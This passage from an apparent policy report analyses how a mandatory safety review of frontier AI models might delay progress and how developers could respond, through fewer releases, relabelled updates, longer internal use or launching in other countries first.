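A 14-day wait can delay AI progress by more than 14 days, because it can recur with every generation of models and hold up work on the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the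 frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. These estimates concern the pace of research, and reviewers could still find serious faults in a particular model in the same amount of time.

### How firms could respond to a costly review

A mandatory review would also most likely lead developers to release fewer models, with more improvements in each. The square-root formula implies this effect, and the evidence from medical devices fits it, but no one has yet observed it with frontier models.

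Fewer releases would mean fewer reviews, but each would be harder. On METR's trend, AI's time horizon grows by 43% in 57 days and by 106% in 114 days, so after a longer gap between releases, reviewers could reuse less of their earlier evidence. Users would also have less time to get used to a moderately capable model before a much stronger one appeared.

AI developers could also present a new model as an update to an old one. If updates got a lighter review, developers would be tempted to do this, as Boeing was with the 737, and they can choose any version number they like. Whether any developer would do so is conjecture, but a regulator could guard against it by basing the depth of review on test results or the amount of additional training instead of the name.

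If the review applied only to public release, a developer might use the model internally for longer and still benefit from it, because its researchers could use it to build the next one. METR found a nearly doubled rate of improvement at Anthropic, which suggests how valuable such use can be.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Gadinis, Anthropic widened access in July, after the government had agreed. This shows that a long period of restricted use is commercially possible, though not necessarily that a review fee would cause one.

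Keeping a model internal for longer before release could make the public safer from misuse but increase the danger of an accident inside the company. According to Constantin, the law Amodei proposes would therefore require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally. A developer could not avoid this review by postponing the release, but each model would need more reviews.

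Finally, a company could launch in another country first. In May 2023, Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries, but it left out the European Union until July, while Ireland's data protection authority waited for information about privacy. That delay concerned privacy law, but a safety review could have the same effect. Countries with small markets are more at risk of such delays, since a developer loses less by launching there last.

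American developers would find it harder to avoid a US review this way. The United States is a very large market, and its government can restrict what its companies offer abroad, as it did in June 2026 when it blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, according to Claims Journal. A company might still move its headquarters or train its models elsewhere, but it would need data centres, chips and staff there. None of the leading American developers is known to have moved to avoid review.
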